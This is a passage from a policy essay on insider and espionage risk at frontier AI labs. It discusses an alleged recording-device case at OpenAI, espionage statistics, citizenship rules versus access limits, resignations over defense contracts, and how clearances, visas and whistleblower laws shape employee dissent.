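In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. Alfozan had no authority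 to attend meetings there.

On September 30, an OpenAI team that searches for hidden surveillance devices found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. The company thinks someone installed it about two days earlier. Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*, reported that OpenAI then worked with the FBI on when to fire Alfozan, and restricted his access to its systems and parts of the office. But on October 5 he allegedly got back into the conference room and felt behind the television. Around the same day, he allegedly left a bag containing a similar device and his own identification in another room.

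In a later court filing, prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family had been in frequent contact with Alfozan since 2025 and repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). Alfozan allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. He had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for October 12, three days after his arrest. Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official paid for his family's flight out of the country.

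A jury has not heard these allegations. Alfozan is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He is not charged with espionage, although prosecutors have said more serious charges could follow. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. His lawyers declined to comment. He was in custody in mid-October, with a hearing set for October 19 on whether the government could hold him until trial.

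His immigration status is also uncertain. One report said he held a green card, but no official source has confirmed it, and Forlini noted that the FBI had not specified his status as a US resident. If he held a green card, the deemed-export rules would not have applied to him, but if he was on a work visa, OpenAI would have needed a license to show him technology controlled for Saudi Arabia. He ordinarily could not have held a security clearance with either status.

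None of those rules applied to the conference room, because the meetings there were confidential but not classified, and OpenAI had already decided that Alfozan should not attend them. If the allegations are true, physical security failed, and OpenAI could have prevented the recording with a better lock, whatever his nationality.

The case also shows the limits of rules aimed at particular countries. Saudi Arabia is a US partner, and the January 2025 text of the ITAR did not set a policy of denial for its nationals. A lab that followed Michael's reasoning and worried mainly about Chinese staff could have missed Alfozan.

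In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen who had worked at Twitter, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors had also charged his colleague Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi citizen, with looking up the accounts of the kingdom's critics, but he had flown to Saudi Arabia before they could arrest him. A citizens-only rule at Twitter would have excluded Alzabarah but not Abouammo.

### What the espionage statistics measure

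Individual cases can show that a rule sometimes fails, but not how often. Two researchers have assembled larger samples.

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for a Pentagon research center, covers 173 Americans who spied or tried to between 1947 and 2007. Her 2017 update extends the sample to 209 people and the period to 2015. Herbig found in 2008 that those who started after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized citizens and to have relatives or other ties abroad. Divided loyalty had also become a more common motive.

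Herbig's findings support asking about foreign ties, which adjudicators already do when they decide on a clearance. They have little bearing on whether to exclude non-citizens, because she studied espionage by Americans. They also don't measure the risk posed by a naturalized citizen, which would require knowing how many naturalized citizens had access to secrets in each period. If agencies hired more of them after 1990, for instance for their language skills, their share of the spies could have risen even if each of them was no more likely to spy than before.

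In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute identified 1,485 people who spied or committed related crimes on American soil from 1990 to 2019. Of these, 890 (60%) were born abroad, 583 were born in the United States, and 12 were of unknown origin. Over the same period, immigrants rose from about 8% to about 14% of the population.

That large difference is the best statistical support for the view that foreign origin matters, but it is a poor guide for a lab. Nowrasteh sorted people by birthplace, so his foreign-born group includes naturalized citizens, whom a citizenship rule would let in. He also counted more than the theft of secrets. Mexico is among the five most common foreign birthplaces in his data, probably because of cases such as weapons smuggling. Companies were the victims in only about a sixth of the cases.

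Another problem with the comparison to the whole population is that most people have no access to secrets. Immigrants are more common in engineering and research than in the workforce as a whole, so a larger share of them could take a company's technology. Among people with equal access, the gap in commercial theft is probably smaller than the population figures imply. For government secrets, the figures probably understate the relative risk from non-citizens, because few of them can get access.

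Both samples also leave out spies who were never caught. Investigators tend to find more offenders in the groups they watch most closely. From 2018 to 2022, the Justice Department ran a China Initiative, which prioritized economic espionage and other cases linked to China. Its prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an MIT engineering professor and naturalized citizen, in 2021 over his Chinese connections and dropped the case a year later. A program like that can raise the number of Chinese-born people in the statistics even if they steal no more often than before. But foreign intelligence services may train their recruits to avoid detection, in which case the statistics could understate the risk, and nobody knows which error is larger.

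Even taken at face value, Nowrasteh's count of 890 foreign-born offenders over 30 years comes to only about 30 a year. The immigrant population grew from about 20 million to about 45 million over that period, so the rate was very roughly one person in a million each year. The rate at a frontier lab must be higher, because employees have far more to steal and foreign governments have more reason to approach them. But unless it is thousands of times higher, nearly everyone a citizenship rule excludes would never have stolen anything.

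### Citizenship compared with limits on access

A lab deciding whether to restrict its foreign staff also has to consider other uses of the same effort, such as letting fewer people, of any nationality, copy its most valuable files.

Suppose a lab has 1,200 employees who are citizens and 800 who are not, and each citizen with access to the model weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing them in a given year. The next table shows the expected number of thefts a year under different assumptions about non-citizens. In the citizens-only columns, the lab has replaced every non-citizen with an equally capable American. The figures are invented because no real ones exist.

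| Risk from a non-citizen | All 2,000 have access | All 2,000, citizens only | 100 have access, same mix | 100, citizens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a citizen | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Twice as high | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Ten times as high | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.046 | 0.010 |

Even if non-citizens were ten times as risky as citizens, replacing them all with citizens would prevent 78% of the expected thefts. Limiting access to 100 people of any nationality would prevent 95% and let the lab keep its 800 foreign employees.

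If the gap in risk is that wide, a citizenship rule would still help among the 100, cutting the expected rate from one theft in about 22 years to one in 100 years. If non-citizens are only twice as risky, the rule would cut the rate only from one theft in about 71 years to one in 100. The case for adding the rule therefore depends on how much riskier non-citizens are, which nobody has measured for lab employees.

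The example overstates the benefit of access limits because it assumes that a would-be thief is no more likely than anyone else to be among the 100. A patient spy would try to get one of those jobs. Access limits also protect weights better than ideas, because few people need to copy a complete model, but a researcher who improves the training method has to understand it. Ding used files from Google's ordinary work, and restricting access to every such file would have slowed his honest colleagues too.

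### Watching contacts and conduct

Both the Google and OpenAI cases had warning signs unrelated to nationality. Ding uploaded company files to a personal account for about a year. While he was in China, he had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building so he would appear to be at work. Alfozan allegedly used a workplace software tool to ask where OpenAI's leaders held meetings and what was on the rooms' calendars, and cameras recorded him near the conference room on several dates.

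Such things are hard to notice in time. Google discovered the extent of Ding's uploads only after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of his own company. Many employees look up meeting rooms, and most people who move files to a personal account are being careless or want to work at home. A system sensitive enough to catch every thief would also accuse many innocent people. Managers may also be quicker to see a threat in an ambiguous act by a Chinese engineer than in the same act by an American.

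Questions about foreign contacts have some of the same problems, but they are closer than citizenship to the source of the risk. If Alfozan had answered such questions truthfully, they might have revealed his alleged messages with a Saudi royal. A dishonest employee can lie about contacts more easily than about a passport.

Labs have recently invested heavily in vetting and monitoring staff and restricting their access. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and has different access rules for areas where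 staff meet visitors and areas where they meet privately. Anthropic says it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Meta keeps its superintelligence lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

These measures are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI had already hired Mahairas when someone hid the recorder in its conference room. Its search team found the device quickly, but its door controls apparently failed twice. The labs have not published how many thefts they have prevented or how many employees they have wrongly suspected.

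Citizenship has practical advantages over these methods. A lab can check it in minutes, and the answer does not depend on an investigator's judgment. Citizenship may also matter after a crime, because someone with a foreign passport and a family home abroad can more easily escape prosecution, as Alzabarah did, and may be less afraid of getting caught. Americans can flee too, but fewer have another government willing to take them in. A government protecting its own secrets may also worry that investigators in Washington cannot easily check an applicant's early life in Riyadh or Shanghai.

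That last difficulty applies equally to people who naturalize as adults. The clearance system checks citizenship first and then investigates the applicant's background. Dongfan Chung, a naturalized citizen and engineer who worked on the space shuttle for Rockwell and Boeing, passed both checks and held a Secret clearance, but in 2009 a judge convicted him of economic espionage for China. A lab that required citizenship without the investigation would be relying on the part of the system that reveals least about the individual.

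A check of citizenship documents can also fail if the applicant uses a false identity. Constantin reported that before Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, the company told investors that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and that it expected more to try. North Korean workers have used Americans' stolen identities to get remote jobs at US companies. A citizens-only rule would give such impostors a reason to steal an American's identity rather than that of someone of another nationality.

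Anthropic also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. Neither a passport check nor an interview at hiring would reveal a threat made to an engineer's family two years later. The lab would probably have to learn about it from the engineer, who has more reason to report it if she expects help than if she expects to lose her access.

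## Who joins and who leaves labs that take defense work

A defense contract can change who works at a lab without its managers wanting it to. Four separate processes could cause this, and each would show up differently in the lab's personnel records.

| Process | What happens | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion by rule | The law closes some jobs to foreign staff, whatever their views | Non-citizens missing from classified projects but not from the rest of the lab |
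| Objectors leaving | People who oppose the work resign | More resignations after the contract, among Americans as well as foreigners |
| Supporters arriving | People who want to do the work apply | More applicants who give the defense work as a reason for applying |
| Foreigners avoiding the lab | Foreign researchers expect exclusion and go elsewhere | Fewer foreign applicants, and more refused offers than among Americans |

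Suppose the researcher from Hyderabad resigns six months after her lab signs its contract. She may disapprove of intelligence work, she may be tired of fixing errors she cannot see, or a rival may have offered her twice the pay. A count of staff by citizenship would look the same in each case. The lab would have to find out why she left and whether Americans on similar teams were leaving at the same rate.

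Even good records have to be compared with those of a similar lab without defense work to isolate the effect of that work. In a hypothetical case, a lab signs a Pentagon contract in a year when visas also become more expensive, and the share of foreign candidates who accept its job offers falls by 10 percentage points. At the similar lab the share falls by 6 points, presumably because of the visas, which leaves 4 points to explain. If the share of Americans who accept also falls by 3 points at the defense lab and stays the same at the other, dislike of military work probably explains about 3 of the 4 points, and fear of being excluded because of citizenship probably explains the last one. This assumes that Americans and foreigners dislike military work equally, which may be wrong.

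Labs have figures on who joins and who leaves but do not publish them. A suitable comparison lab would also be hard to find, because most of the large American developers, including Anthropic, have done classified work or agreed to do it.

### What AI researchers said in 2019 and 2020

Two surveys asked AI researchers directly about military work. Both predate ChatGPT and the labs' current contracts, so they don't show what researchers think now.

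In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 researchers invited, 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. It asked whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on particular military uses of AI. For lethal autonomous weapons, 58% were strongly opposed, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics.

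The survey then asked opponents what they would do if their own organization took up the work. For autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid the project, and 42% (31% of all the researchers) said they would resign or threaten to. The answer combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. Respondents were also more likely than nonrespondents to be academics.

Researchers' opinions differed little by the country of their first degree. This is some evidence against the idea that foreigners leave defense labs because they object more than Americans do, although where someone earned a first degree is only a rough guide to citizenship.

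Georgetown's CSET surveyed people in industry and got results more favorable to the Pentagon. For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), researchers emailed about 4,000 people with AI skills at companies in six American metropolitan areas between March and May 2020, and 160 replied (4%). Of those who gave their citizenship, 81% were Americans.

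The main question was whether people generally felt "negative, neutral, or positive" about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding. Of the 140 people who answered, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral, and less than a quarter were negative.

People's willingness to work on a contract depended heavily on the project. Aiken and colleagues showed each person one of several imaginary contracts that their employer might bid for. Of those shown a contract for predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it, compared with 42% of those shown a contract for augmented-reality headsets to make American soldiers more effective in battle. The 42% represents eight of only 19 people, so sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 23% and 64%. Resigning was among the responses that the fewest people considered.

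In the survey, people who felt positive about Pentagon work were more likely than those who felt negative to count clearance requirements among its drawbacks. Only 6% of the negative group did so, mostly because they had larger objections, such as how the military would use the technology. Clearance rules may therefore frustrate people who are shut out of defense projects that would otherwise attract them.

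Respondents who had worked for an employer with Pentagon contracts were more positive than those who had not. Supporters may have chosen those employers, objectors may have left them, or the work may have changed people's minds. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. Some respondents said that concerns about the Pentagon had affected where they worked, which is direct evidence of sorting, but only 72 people answered that question.

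CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compared these results with those of a second survey and concluded that most technology professionals in both were comfortable working on Pentagon projects. Zhang and colleagues' results do not contradict this, because Zhang and colleagues asked about autonomous weapons, while CSET's main question was about Pentagon funding in general. A frontier lab's contract can cover anything from paperwork to targeting, so employees may disagree about which survey question describes it.

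Newer studies do not fill the gap. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) found little research, beyond anecdotal case studies, on whether ethical concerns keep AI companies from working with the Pentagon. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) used a January 2026 survey of 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Their views may affect politics, but they are weak evidence of whether an engineer at OpenAI will quit.

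### Resignations over defense contracts

The best-known precedent is Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google worked on it under an 18-month contract. In 2018 thousands of employees protested and several resigned, as Aiken and colleagues recount. Press reports at the time put the number of resignations at about a dozen, or about one in 7,000 of the roughly 85,000 people then employed by Google's parent company. Google still decided not to renew the contract, which suggests that the protest and resignations influenced the company far more than the loss of staff alone would have.

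At OpenAI, the clearest case is Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics since November 2024 and resigned in March 2026 over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She cited surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and weapons that kill without human authorization, which she called "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). Her stated objection is narrower than one to all military work. Nolan wrote in the same month that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy. OpenAI employs thousands of people, so one departure is well under 0.1% of its staff.

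Google lost more people publicly after it announced a classified agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, left after spending two months trying to prevent Google's deal with the government. He wrote on X that Google could not veto how the government used its models (Fortune, 2026). In his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he called the contract's restrictions even weaker than OpenAI's and said he could not stay in good conscience. In June, René Mayrhofer, a Google director who worked on Android phone security, resigned over the company's Pentagon contracts (Collins, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, 2026).

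Two more DeepMind employees left in October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, said Google's oversight was too weak for it to deploy AI safely in classified settings, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, objected to Google's work for the American and Israeli militaries.

Liguori, an Italian living in London, had been working on AI that routes electricity more efficiently, a job that no clearance rule affected. Her resignation would reduce the proportion of foreigners on Google's staff, but an American colleague could have resigned for the same reasons. According to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she stopped working the day after Google announced the April deal, using sick leave and vacation, but did not resign until about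 six months later. A count of resignations over the summer would therefore not have included her.

These people had reasons to leave besides military work. Turner's campaign began with Google's sales to companies that supply immigration enforcement. Liguori told colleagues that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society at all. Biddle also describes a wave of researchers who quit other AI jobs because they feared that AI might turn against humanity.

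It is less clear whether defense work led Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to leave. In March 2026 he joined a court brief that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon, and on August 5 he announced that he was leaving Google. Turner, who had reason to want Dean as an ally, noted that no public information tied Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted terms similar to OpenAI's. Even if few people left over them, that would not show that defense work has no effect on who works there. Musk's SpaceX has launched military satellites for years, so people who dislike such work may never have applied to xAI. Objectors are most likely to resign from labs that once promised to stay out of military work, as DeepMind did, because those labs hired them on that understanding.

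### How the resignations compare with ordinary turnover

Three named DeepMind employees, Turner, Kirsch and Liguori, left over military contracts in 2026. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts* reported that the nearly 200 people who signed a letter in 2024 were about 5% of DeepMind's workforce, which implies about 4,000 employees at that time. Three people are less than 0.1% of that total.

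If a tenth of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 staff leave in an ordinary year, which is only an assumption, about 400 people go. The standard deviation is √(4,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 19, so chance alone would usually move that number by up to 38 in either direction. Thirty people could therefore resign quietly over military work without making the total look unusual. A much larger exodus would be obvious. In a survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of respondents said they would resign or threaten to over autonomous weapons. If the same share of DeepMind's staff had quit, it would have lost about 1,240 people, three times the assumed ordinary number.

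DeepMind lost more staff in the same year as the defense contract, but those losses cannot be used to measure objections to defense work because the company had other problems that year. An August article in Fortune (2026) described delayed models, including one that had missed three release deadlines, as well as departures of prominent staff and a fight over defense contracts. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that rivals were offering pay more typical of professional athletes. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), some sources blamed low morale on the military deal and others on the feeling of being one step behind competitors.

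The named cases are probably an undercount. Liguori told the BBC that her contract barred her from criticizing Google for the rest of her life, and that colleagues feared retaliation. The BBC found that other employees had resigned or were about to, and one who remained said many people with strong feelings on the subject had already left. In November, Breese (2026) reported in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that Liguori's challenge had helped force Google to reverse course on gagging former staff. If that change lasts, more people may explain why they left, so the number of known objectors could rise even if resignations do not.

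Employees who object to defense work may also stay. DeepMind's British staff began trying to unionize in May, after the Pentagon deal. But an anonymous employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for DeepMind's original mission might leave, and that young researchers could replace them in a "changing of the guard". If that happened, the lab's attitude to military work might change considerably with little effect on its size or mix of nationalities.

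### Recruits from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

Several former officials have joined AI labs, most visibly OpenAI. The company put Paul Nakasone, a retired Army general and former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in June 2024. In November 2026 it hired Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as Army Secretary two months earlier after reported clashes with Pete Hegseth. Driscoll will advise governments and companies on using AI for national security. An academic interviewed for *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) saw Driscoll's hiring as part of a trend of recruiting senior officials to strengthen OpenAI's business with the government.

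Such appointments show that OpenAI wants people with government experience, but not that its defense work attracts supporters who would otherwise have stayed away. A lab also needs people who already hold clearances to run its secure facilities. If veterans' applications for ordinary research jobs rose after the contract, relative to their applications to other technology companies, that would be one piece of evidence that defense work attracts people.

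A career at the Pentagon doesn't reliably predict someone's views on the limits of military AI. Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official, now leads OpenAI's work on those limits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company has written bans on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance into its work for the Pentagon. Her experience may help her notice when a harmless-looking request would violate one of those bans, but it may also make her more sympathetic to the Pentagon.

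Anthropic also recruits people with national security backgrounds, despite its dispute with the Pentagon. Constantin reports that in 2025 it set up a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and former senator Roy Blunt. Anthropic and OpenAI would both need people with that background to guard against spies even if they had no defense contracts. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a lab accepted or refused the Pentagon's terms by counting the former intelligence officers it employs.

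The refusal may have attracted people too. More than 30 researchers at OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic in court, but they did so while working for its competitors. Comparing applications to Anthropic before and after its refusal would be a better test, but the company was growing fast and sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it would probably have attracted more applicants anyway. It would help to know how many candidates chose it over OpenAI or Google and gave the refusal as their reason.

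Those candidates might not oppose the military. Anthropic objected to two uses of its models, not to defense work in general, so an engineer with Kalinowski's concerns could be comfortable there, though someone who opposes all military work might not be.

### Whether foreign researchers stay away

A foreign researcher has reason to hesitate before joining a lab with a growing classified business, because she may miss out on the projects that lead to promotion. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive gave her another reason to worry, since it showed that she could lose access to her employer's newest models in an afternoon. But the directive applied to Anthropic, the lab that had refused the Pentagon's terms. A foreigner who had chosen Anthropic to avoid working for a defense contractor would have been worse off that month than one at OpenAI. If the episode discouraged people, it was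 probably from working at American labs in general.

Although the ban was short, Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, so a cautious candidate choosing a job for the next five years could reasonably expect another attempt. Others might dismiss the ban as a freak event. Accounts of the directive don't show how many candidates expected another attempt.

The 2025 H-1B fee also applies whether or not an employer does defense work. It may keep foreigners out of American labs, but it gives them no reason to prefer one lab to another. The visa filings described earlier are consistent with this, because they rose by similar amounts at Anthropic and OpenAI even though the two companies soon took opposite positions on the Pentagon's terms. The filings show whom the labs wanted to employ, but not who declined an offer or never applied, and they end before the June directive.

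A researcher who decides against an American lab has several places to go, and each solves a different problem.

Working in London removes the need for an American visa, and British vetting is open to some foreign nationals. American export law still applies, because sending controlled technology from California to a London office is an ordinary export. Under the June directive, moving to an Anthropic office in London would not have restored access to the two models. Liguori's case shows that moving to London also doesn't help someone who objects to military work on principle.

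Moving to Paris would suit the Frenchman on the team better than his teammates. He could work there without a visa and seek a French clearance as a citizen, while the researcher from Hyderabad would still be a foreigner. Mistral, the best-known French developer, also works with the French armed forces, so he could still end up doing defense work there, but his citizenship would no longer exclude him from it.

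An Indian researcher waiting for an American green card could become a citizen sooner by moving to Toronto. A permanent resident of Canada can apply for citizenship after living there for three years, while she may wait 16 years or more in the American queue. H-1B holders in the United States have shown interest in this option. When Canada offered them work permits in July 2023, it reached its cap of 10,000 applications within two days. The offer was not limited to AI researchers, though, and applicants could get a permit as insurance and never move. Canada also has fewer frontier-scale projects, so she might have to give up the work she most wants to do.

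China is a realistic alternative mainly for Chinese researchers. It has strong labs, and Chinese citizens need no visa to work there and would be near family. Yet 87 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample were still at US institutions in 2025. This is the closest figure we have to a rate for foreign researchers' choices, and it is evidence against a large exodus up to that year. It cannot measure the effect of the 2026 directive. It also covers only people who had already built careers in the United States, so it would miss a student in Beijing who read about the directive and took a job at a Chinese lab.

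## How clearances and visas affect dissent

Many employees who dislike their lab's defense work stay in their jobs, and some try to change the work from inside. Clearance rules keep most of them from knowing what a classified project does and forbid those who do know from telling anyone else. Officials can also withdraw a clearance with little review by the courts. A visa holder who loses her job can also lose the right to live in the country.

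Few people face both kinds of pressure, since visa holders ordinarily cannot hold clearances. In the hypothetical lab of 100 researchers, about 25 have clearances and 35 have work visas, which leaves about 40 with neither. Those 40 would have the least to lose by protesting, but they would know almost nothing about the classified work.

### What uncleared staff can object to

If intelligence analysts use a lab's model to summarize intercepted messages, a French employee without a clearance can read the lab's published usage policy and press reports about the contract, and can object to the contract or its terms. But he cannot find out whether analysts use the summaries to decide whom to watch, or how often the model confuses two people with the same name. When he complains that the system is dangerous, a manager, who may not know how the customer uses it either, can reply that the employee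 does not know.

In April 2026, more than 600 Google employees asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse all classified work for the Pentagon. They feared that such deals would keep workers from knowing how the military used their technology, according to Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai* (2026). ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use* reported that the signers also warned that harmful uses could occur without employees' knowledge on classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet.

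Secrecy seems to have made the signers' demand broader. Employees who cannot inspect individual uses have to trust all of them or none. Refusing all classified work will be harder for a company than dropping one project, because it also rules out uses that many of the signers might have accepted, such as translating documents or scheduling repairs.

### The duty to stay silent

Clearance holders must sign Standard Form 312, the government's standard nondisclosure agreement, before they see classified information. It binds them for life unless the government releases them in writing, even after they leave the project or the lab. Those who break it can lose their clearance and their job, and the government can sue to stop a publication or to take the money they earned from it. Some disclosures are also crimes. People who work with compartmented intelligence sign a further agreement to submit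 any writing about it for official review before they publish.

Under the agreement, he can oppose military AI in public, sign a petition or criticize the published terms of a contract, but he cannot supply evidence. If a newspaper reports that the model chose a building that the military bombed, he cannot confirm or correct the story. He may also avoid signing a petition about the project because his colleagues could guess from his signature what he had seen.

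Company agreements can silence people who have never held a clearance. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June 2024, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns about risks. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that one of the former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. However, a lab cannot release its staff from the government's agreements as it can from its own.

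### How officials can end a clearance

The leading case on withdrawn clearances, *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988), did not involve protest. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a submarine refit base in Bremerton, Washington. The Navy denied him the clearance his job required, citing his criminal record and past drinking, and then dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints about dismissals. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the board could review whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedure, but not the substance of the Navy's decision. According to Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Court accepted that such decisions can usually be appealed, but thought national security was an exception.

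Officials could use a legitimate concern as a pretext against a dissenter. The colleague from Ohio might complain that analysts trust the model too much, and learn six months later that officials want to revoke his clearance over unpaid taxes. He can ordinarily dispute the facts before a Pentagon administrative judge. If he loses, a federal court is very unlikely to reweigh the evidence. Title VII also lets an employer dismiss someone who fails a clearance requirement that a statute or executive order imposes on the job.

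Later in 1988 the Supreme Court allowed a former CIA employee to bring constitutional claims over his dismissal, so *Egan* does not rule out every court challenge, though it leaves little room for one. Abdel Moniem El-Ganayni, an Egyptian-born physicist and naturalized citizen, worked for a contractor at a government nuclear laboratory near Pittsburgh. The Energy Department revoked his clearance in 2008, and he lost his job. He argued that officials were punishing him for criticizing the FBI and American foreign policy. In 2010 a federal appeals court agreed that it could hear constitutional claims. It dismissed his free-speech claim, however, because deciding it would have meant judging the department's reasons for the revocation, so the public never learned whether he was right about those reasons.

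Officials can remove a critic from a project without revoking his clearance. A program manager can decide that the critic no longer has a need-to-know, which ends his access. His lab may then move him to commercial work at the same salary, which would leave him little to appeal.

### What a visa holder risks

Federal immigration rules normally let an H-1B worker stay in the country for up to 60 days after losing her job, or until her permitted stay expires if that comes sooner. If the lab dismisses the researcher from Hyderabad on March 1, another employer must file a petition for her by about April 30. Otherwise she has to change status or leave. O-1 holders have the same grace period. The Frenchman's green card does not depend on his employer, so he has no deadline for finding another job.

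She may also lose progress toward permanent residence. If the government has approved the lab's immigrant petition for her, she can usually keep her place in the green-card queue, but her next employer normally has to test the American labor market again. If she loses her job before that approval, she may have to start again.

These rules are a greater threat to an ordinary software tester than to a leading researcher, whom several rivals might hire within a week. They apply to any dismissal, whether or not the lab does defense work. A defense contract gives employees another reason to protest, and it makes the government that controls their visas a customer of the lab. In March 2025 the US government revoked the visa of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, and detained her for about six weeks. She had co-written a student newspaper article about the university's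 response to the war in Gaza. No comparable case at a frontier lab is publicly known, but a visa holder may still have Öztürk's case in mind when deciding whether to sign a letter about the Pentagon.

### Legal channels for cleared staff

A cleared engineer who discovers wrongdoing can report it without breaking his nondisclosure agreement if he goes to an official authorized to receive the information. The most common recipients are inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government agencies. The engineer's rights depend on whose contract he works on and what he reports.

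| Legal route | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon contractor statute | Lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority connected with a contract, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Excludes disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence contractor statute | Similar wrongdoing, if the employee reports it to an approved official or a congressional intelligence committee | No right to sue over a reprisal |
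| "Urgent concern" complaint to Congress | A serious problem, abuse or violation of law in a classified intelligence activity | Excludes differences of opinion about public policy |

On an ordinary Pentagon contract, an engineer who learns that a manager has falsified a model's test results can tell the Pentagon's inspector general, a member of Congress or the lab's own investigators. If the lab demotes him for it, he has three years to complain to the inspector general. He can sue the lab if the Pentagon denies relief or does not act within the roughly seven months the law allows, a period both sides can agree to extend.

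An engineer on an intelligence project can send an urgent concern to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees. The engineer can also approach the committees directly, but must first notify the inspector general and follow instructions for doing so securely. A separate law forbids officials to revoke a clearance in retaliation for a protected report. A panel of inspectors general can review such a case but can only recommend that the agency restore the clearance.

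None of these routes helps much with an objection to lawful policy. If the military uses the model to help select targets, and its lawyers have approved the strikes, an engineer who thinks machines should have no part in killing has no violation to report. He could report that the model regularly mistakes ambulances for troop carriers, because that may be a specific danger. But if the model works exactly as the contract requires, he is objecting to the government's choice. Congress left such choices to elected officials, and it probably did not want inspectors general to hear appeals from every employee who disagreed with a war. The lab's employees may consider that reasonable and still have no effective way to raise their main objection.

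Congress may soon strengthen protection against reprisals. A lab can currently defend itself by showing that an official with the proper authority gave it a binding order to act against the employee. The Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act would cover reprisals that a federal employee orders. The House debated the bill on November 30, 2026, and approved it by voice, but postponed the final vote after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026). Wagner's *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs* (2026) reported that the administration, meanwhile, was considering a large expansion of nondisclosure agreements for federal employees. That plan concerns civil servants, but it could make the officials who work alongside a lab's engineers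 more reluctant to support a complaint.

### Whether cleared employees make better critics

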